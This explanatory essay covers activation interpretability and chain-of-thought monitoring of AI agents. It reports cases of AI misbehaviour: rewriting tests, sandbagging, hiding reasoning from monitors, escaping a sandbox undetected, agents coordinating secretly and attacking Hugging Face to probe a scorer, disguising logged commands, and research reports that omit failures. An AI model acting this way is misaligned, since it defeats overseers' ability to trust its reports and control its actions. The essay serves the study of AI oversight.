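The Jacobian lens produces a list of words, and the reader has to work out how they fit together. When Sonnet 4.5 read fabricated search results, the list included "fake" and "injection". The meaning of that list is fairly clear, but many lists are harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe activations in ordinary English.

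A natural language autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers trained the two together and rewarded them for how closely the result matched the original:

activation → description → reconstructed activation

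If an activation comes from a conversation in which the user has mentioned wards and night shifts, the description "the user is probably a nurse" should help the reconstructor approximate it more closely than "the user has a job" would. Training should therefore favour the more informative description.

A retrained copy of the model writes these descriptions, and the original may never mention what they contain, so they are not quite self-reports. This makes them useful for finding what a model leaves out. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these cases with other methods.

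The training doesn't directly reward true or even readable descriptions. A false statement can persist if it helps the reconstructor or makes no difference to it, and a phrase could in principle come to convey information between the two parts while misleading a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied. This shows that the text depends on the activation and so is grounded to some extent, but each claim in it still needs checking.

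*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Šekrst and Geld, points out that even a correct description of a model's internal state may not explain what the model did. For example, a model might recommend a drug while its activations represent that the user is a nurse, but it might have recommended the same drug to anyone. The only way to find out whether that representation mattered is to change that part of the activations and see whether the recommendation changes.

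With the Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" about as often when Sonnet 4.5 was continuing the passage as when it was naming the language. But when the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the activations, the model still continued the passage in Spanish. Someone reading the activations would have been right both times that the model had identified the language, but could easily have mistaken this for the reason it was writing in Spanish.

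## Reading chains of thought to oversee AI agents

Developers increasingly run language models as agents, which write code, browse the web and use other software for hours with little supervision. Overseers can usually do without an explanation of harmless behavior, such as writing a passage in Spanish, but they would want to know if an agent was about to delete a company's backups. Thousands of agents produce far more text than people could read, so developers have another model, called a monitor, read it and flag anything suspicious. Developers can then block the agent's next action, replace it with a safer one or have a person review the case.

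Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests. The agent can't find the fault, so it rewrites the tests to pass whatever the program does. If its chain of thought contains "I'll just change the tests", the monitor can raise an alarm, even if the text doesn't explain how the agent found the test files or why it gave up on the repair.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses long multiplication to illustrate the difference between faithfulness and monitorability. An agent might use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its chain of thought is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow the working. The team at OpenAI therefore cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability, and considers complete faithfulness too strict a requirement and perhaps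 impossible to measure.

The lower standard works only for problems that someone has thought to look for. A monitor that checks for altered tests would not detect that an agent sorting job applications favored younger candidates.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways in which monitoring can fail. The chain of thought may omit the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form nobody else can understand, or it may be clear but the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion. A better monitor might solve the third problem and perhaps the second, but it can't recover information the text doesn't contain.

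### Why hard tasks put reasoning into text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to contain useful information. A model can't do some tasks without writing out its reasoning, and on others it tends to write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. Researchers from several competing AI companies, as well as universities and government, wrote the paper together, which is unusual for a paper about safety.

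The first reason depends on the transformer, the design that nearly all leading language models use. Information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, so the model can use a result from a later layer in an earlier one only by writing it as text.

As a toy example, suppose a model has 40 layers and can do one step of a puzzle in each. If the puzzle takes 100 steps and each depends on the one before, the model can do at most 40 before it has to write something down, and it will have to write again after step 80. Doing many calculations side by side doesn't help, because step 41 can't start until step 40 is finished.

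This is a good argument that models must do some of their reasoning in the text on sufficiently hard tasks, but it does not show that people can understand that text. To support that further claim, Korbak and colleagues point out that models learn from human writing and so tend to use words in their ordinary senses. Further training could weaken this tendency.

A chain of thought may also leave out the reasoning an overseer most needs to see. An agent planning a complicated theft might have to write out the plan, but deciding to steal could take hardly any calculation. Models often fail to mention simple hints that changed their answers, so they might also fail to mention a simple harmful aim. Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought could contain only harmless-looking reasoning even on a hard task, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

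Developers could make monitoring harder without intending to. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, may let the reasoning drift away from readable English if only the final answer counts. New designs might let models do long calculations in their activations instead of in text. Training that rewards the chain of thought for looking harmless could be worse, because a model might learn to leave out the incriminating parts and still misbehave.

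OpenAI accidentally made that last mistake, grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment, judges that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

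Monitors have caught models writing phrases like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. But Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how often those models needed to write out their reasoning and how often they merely tended to. The difference matters because a model that merely tends to write out its reasoning could stop without becoming less capable.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's behaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the term more broadly, to mean how well overseers can tell what a system is doing from all the available evidence.

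OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some evaluations change one thing in the agent's situation and test whether the monitor can tell from the text why the behaviour changed, as hint tests do. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list beforehand, and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the outcome, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

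OpenAI's score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of other cases not flagged)

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating runs and leaves 95 per cent of honest runs alone scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but leaves no honest runs alone, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

For the first type of evaluation, OpenAI also has to estimate how much of the behaviour the change caused. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 18 of 30 runs with a hint and 6 of 30 without one. The hint raises the rate by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the 18 answers (0.4/0.6).

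A hint that does nothing will still appear to have a positive effect about half the time if there are only 30 runs with it and 30 without. This misled OpenAI at first in a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), where monitorability seemed to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues found that by then the model was hardly sandbagging, so the monitor was looking for a hidden motive in ordinary mistakes. They now use 60 per cent of the runs to decide whether there is an effect and calculate the score from the rest.

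In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those given only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement-learning runs did not make models noticeably harder to monitor, though OpenAI warned that much larger ones might. Scores were very low on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear.

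OpenAI also trained a series of models using different amounts of computing power for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The largest amount was 100 times the smallest. A smaller model that reasoned at length could be nearly as capable as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the disadvantage of choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

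After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors improved more when they could read the chain of thought the model wrote before replying than when they saw only the reply. OpenAI concluded that models are "not forthcoming in their answers to the user" but reveal more in their reasoning. So when a developer asks a model what it did, the chain of thought before the reply may be better evidence than the reply.

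### Signs that monitoring is getting harder

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still offered some reassurance about whether models could hide their reasoning. It reported tests of controllability, a model's ability to change its chain of thought in ways that make it harder to monitor. The models did badly even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer.

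By September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, as reporting that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models on the standard evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI reported this one, so the recommendation had at least some effect.

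Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, later measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control one. Both abilities should make a model harder to monitor. Models that had become better at predicting text in pretraining were better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some changes to the models' design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

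They conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's 2025 finding about reinforcement learning, because the earlier study measured how well monitors performed, while this one measured abilities that could help a model evade them. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability.

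In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. The UK AI Security Institute had expected a decline, but some of these properties were weakening faster than it anticipated.

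*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best model the institute had tested before could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. The argument that hard tasks force models to reason in text still holds for tasks that need long enough chains of steps, but fewer tasks are now hard enough for it to apply.

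Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models omit such content without instructions.

Another experiment tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

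The monitor in that experiment had access only to actions, so the result doesn't show how well a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have done. If anything, it supports reading the reasoning too, provided the reasoning remains informative.

### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to find out why. Two of them work at METR and the other at Redwood Research.

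OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. The designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

After examining about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had obtained the code in the wrong way. Someone who saw only the attack might have guessed that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

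Other evidence supports this. Before the attack began, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret code for any of their tasks, so a list of answers would have been of little use to them. Their message board held more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to deceive the scorer. The agents' interest in Hugging Face also dropped after the attack turned up little about scoring, although many of their runs had ended by then.

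The investigators also checked whether their records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts seemed to have small gaps, so they contained only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity there. The investigators looked for signs that agents had altered or deleted messages, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers about the incident and the data.

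These checks were necessary because some of the records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent had disguised its actions so that the log showed one command when it had run another. In one case, the agent then wrote excitedly in its chain of thought that the trick had worked. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so their chains of thought were sometimes more accurate than the logs of their actions. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this trick, but they could not rule out subtler disguised actions.

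They also had to rely on a model to do most of the reading, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Much of what they learned about the agents' motives therefore came from one model's summaries of what other agents had written about themselves.

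The investigators could not run an experiment to settle the question, because about 95 per cent of the agents came from an unreleased model they had no access to. With access, they could have told a fresh group of agents that the scorer checked only the code, and seen whether those agents still attacked. Their account of the motives is therefore a well-supported inference, but weaker than the result of a hint test, in which researchers change the suspected cause.

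The agents' reasoning also could not show how they had come to behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. Investigators would need access to the training, because an agent can describe its plan without knowing what training made that plan likely.

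### Research write-ups that left out the failures

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had an easier job because they could check the agents' claims against experimental results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours on specialised processors to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that the models had not seen.

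Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement on a generous assessment. Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the method's slowing of training and excluding gains from outside the task's scope. Fable's method did not improve performance. Yet both models wrote reports implying they had succeeded.

They inflated their results partly by repeating almost identical training runs and using the best scores. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the average.

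The models' transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. In its final report, Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing, and only for some of the results. Sol didn't mention them in its report. Both models also wrote little about the existing research they had used, even where their own reasoning made clear that they had relied on it.

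Owen and Bye say the reports were not directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. They don't claim to know whether the models were cheating deliberately or were confused. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use the method, because the report would be misleading either way.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly recreating the human method, which it had apparently memorised. It did not mention the method in its account of its work, but a record of it searching the code for the method's name revealed that it knew the method.

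### How far to rely on the text

The case for using chains of thought now is largely practical. Models already produce them, monitors can read them easily, and in OpenAI's tests they were much more informative than actions and answers alone. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI already uses them to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour, including in agents it runs internally. Tools that read activations can sometimes reveal what a chain of thought leaves out, but they are harder to use and their results also need checking. Although chains of thought are sometimes incomplete, they have exposed real misconduct, and ignoring them would mean giving up that evidence.

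Developers may also be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models to write more informative reasoning improved monitorability, even in models where it had already got worse. But Korbak and colleagues warned about training on the reasoning text, so the value of this approach depends on whether the reward favours informative text or text that merely satisfies the monitor used in training. It is also unclear whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

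The case for independent evidence is strongest when a developer wants to treat a clean chain of thought as a sign of safety. Korbak and colleagues say that a model that doesn't need to write its reasoning down can look harmless while reasoning about something harmful in its activations. For such a model, a clean chain of thought is weak evidence of safety, just as a gap in a think-aloud transcript was weak evidence that no thought had occurred.

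Even a good monitor can miss bad runs and raise many false alarms. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 80 per cent of bad runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. In a million runs, it will catch 800 of the 1,000 bad ones and raise 49,950 false alarms. The false alarms may be tolerable if the agent can easily try again. The 200 missed runs are more worrying, especially as they may include runs by the agents that are best at hiding what they are doing.

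*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before basing a formal argument for a system's safety on its chain of thought. One requirement is evidence that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing down its reasoning. Another is that the text stays readable, or that a second model can translate it reliably. The first requirement has become harder to meet now that a model can skip writing out its reasoning and still do mathematics that would take a student 40 minutes.

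It therefore seems reasonable to act on an alarming chain of thought immediately, since a false alarm usually leads only to a review, but not to give an agent control of a power station just because its reasoning looks innocent. Before doing that, a developer would also need records the agent can't edit, such as action logs stored outside its reach and the results of tests that other people have run. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do what developers now expect of it. If that is right, developers need to build these other checks while they can still compare them with reasoning that is fairly easy to read.
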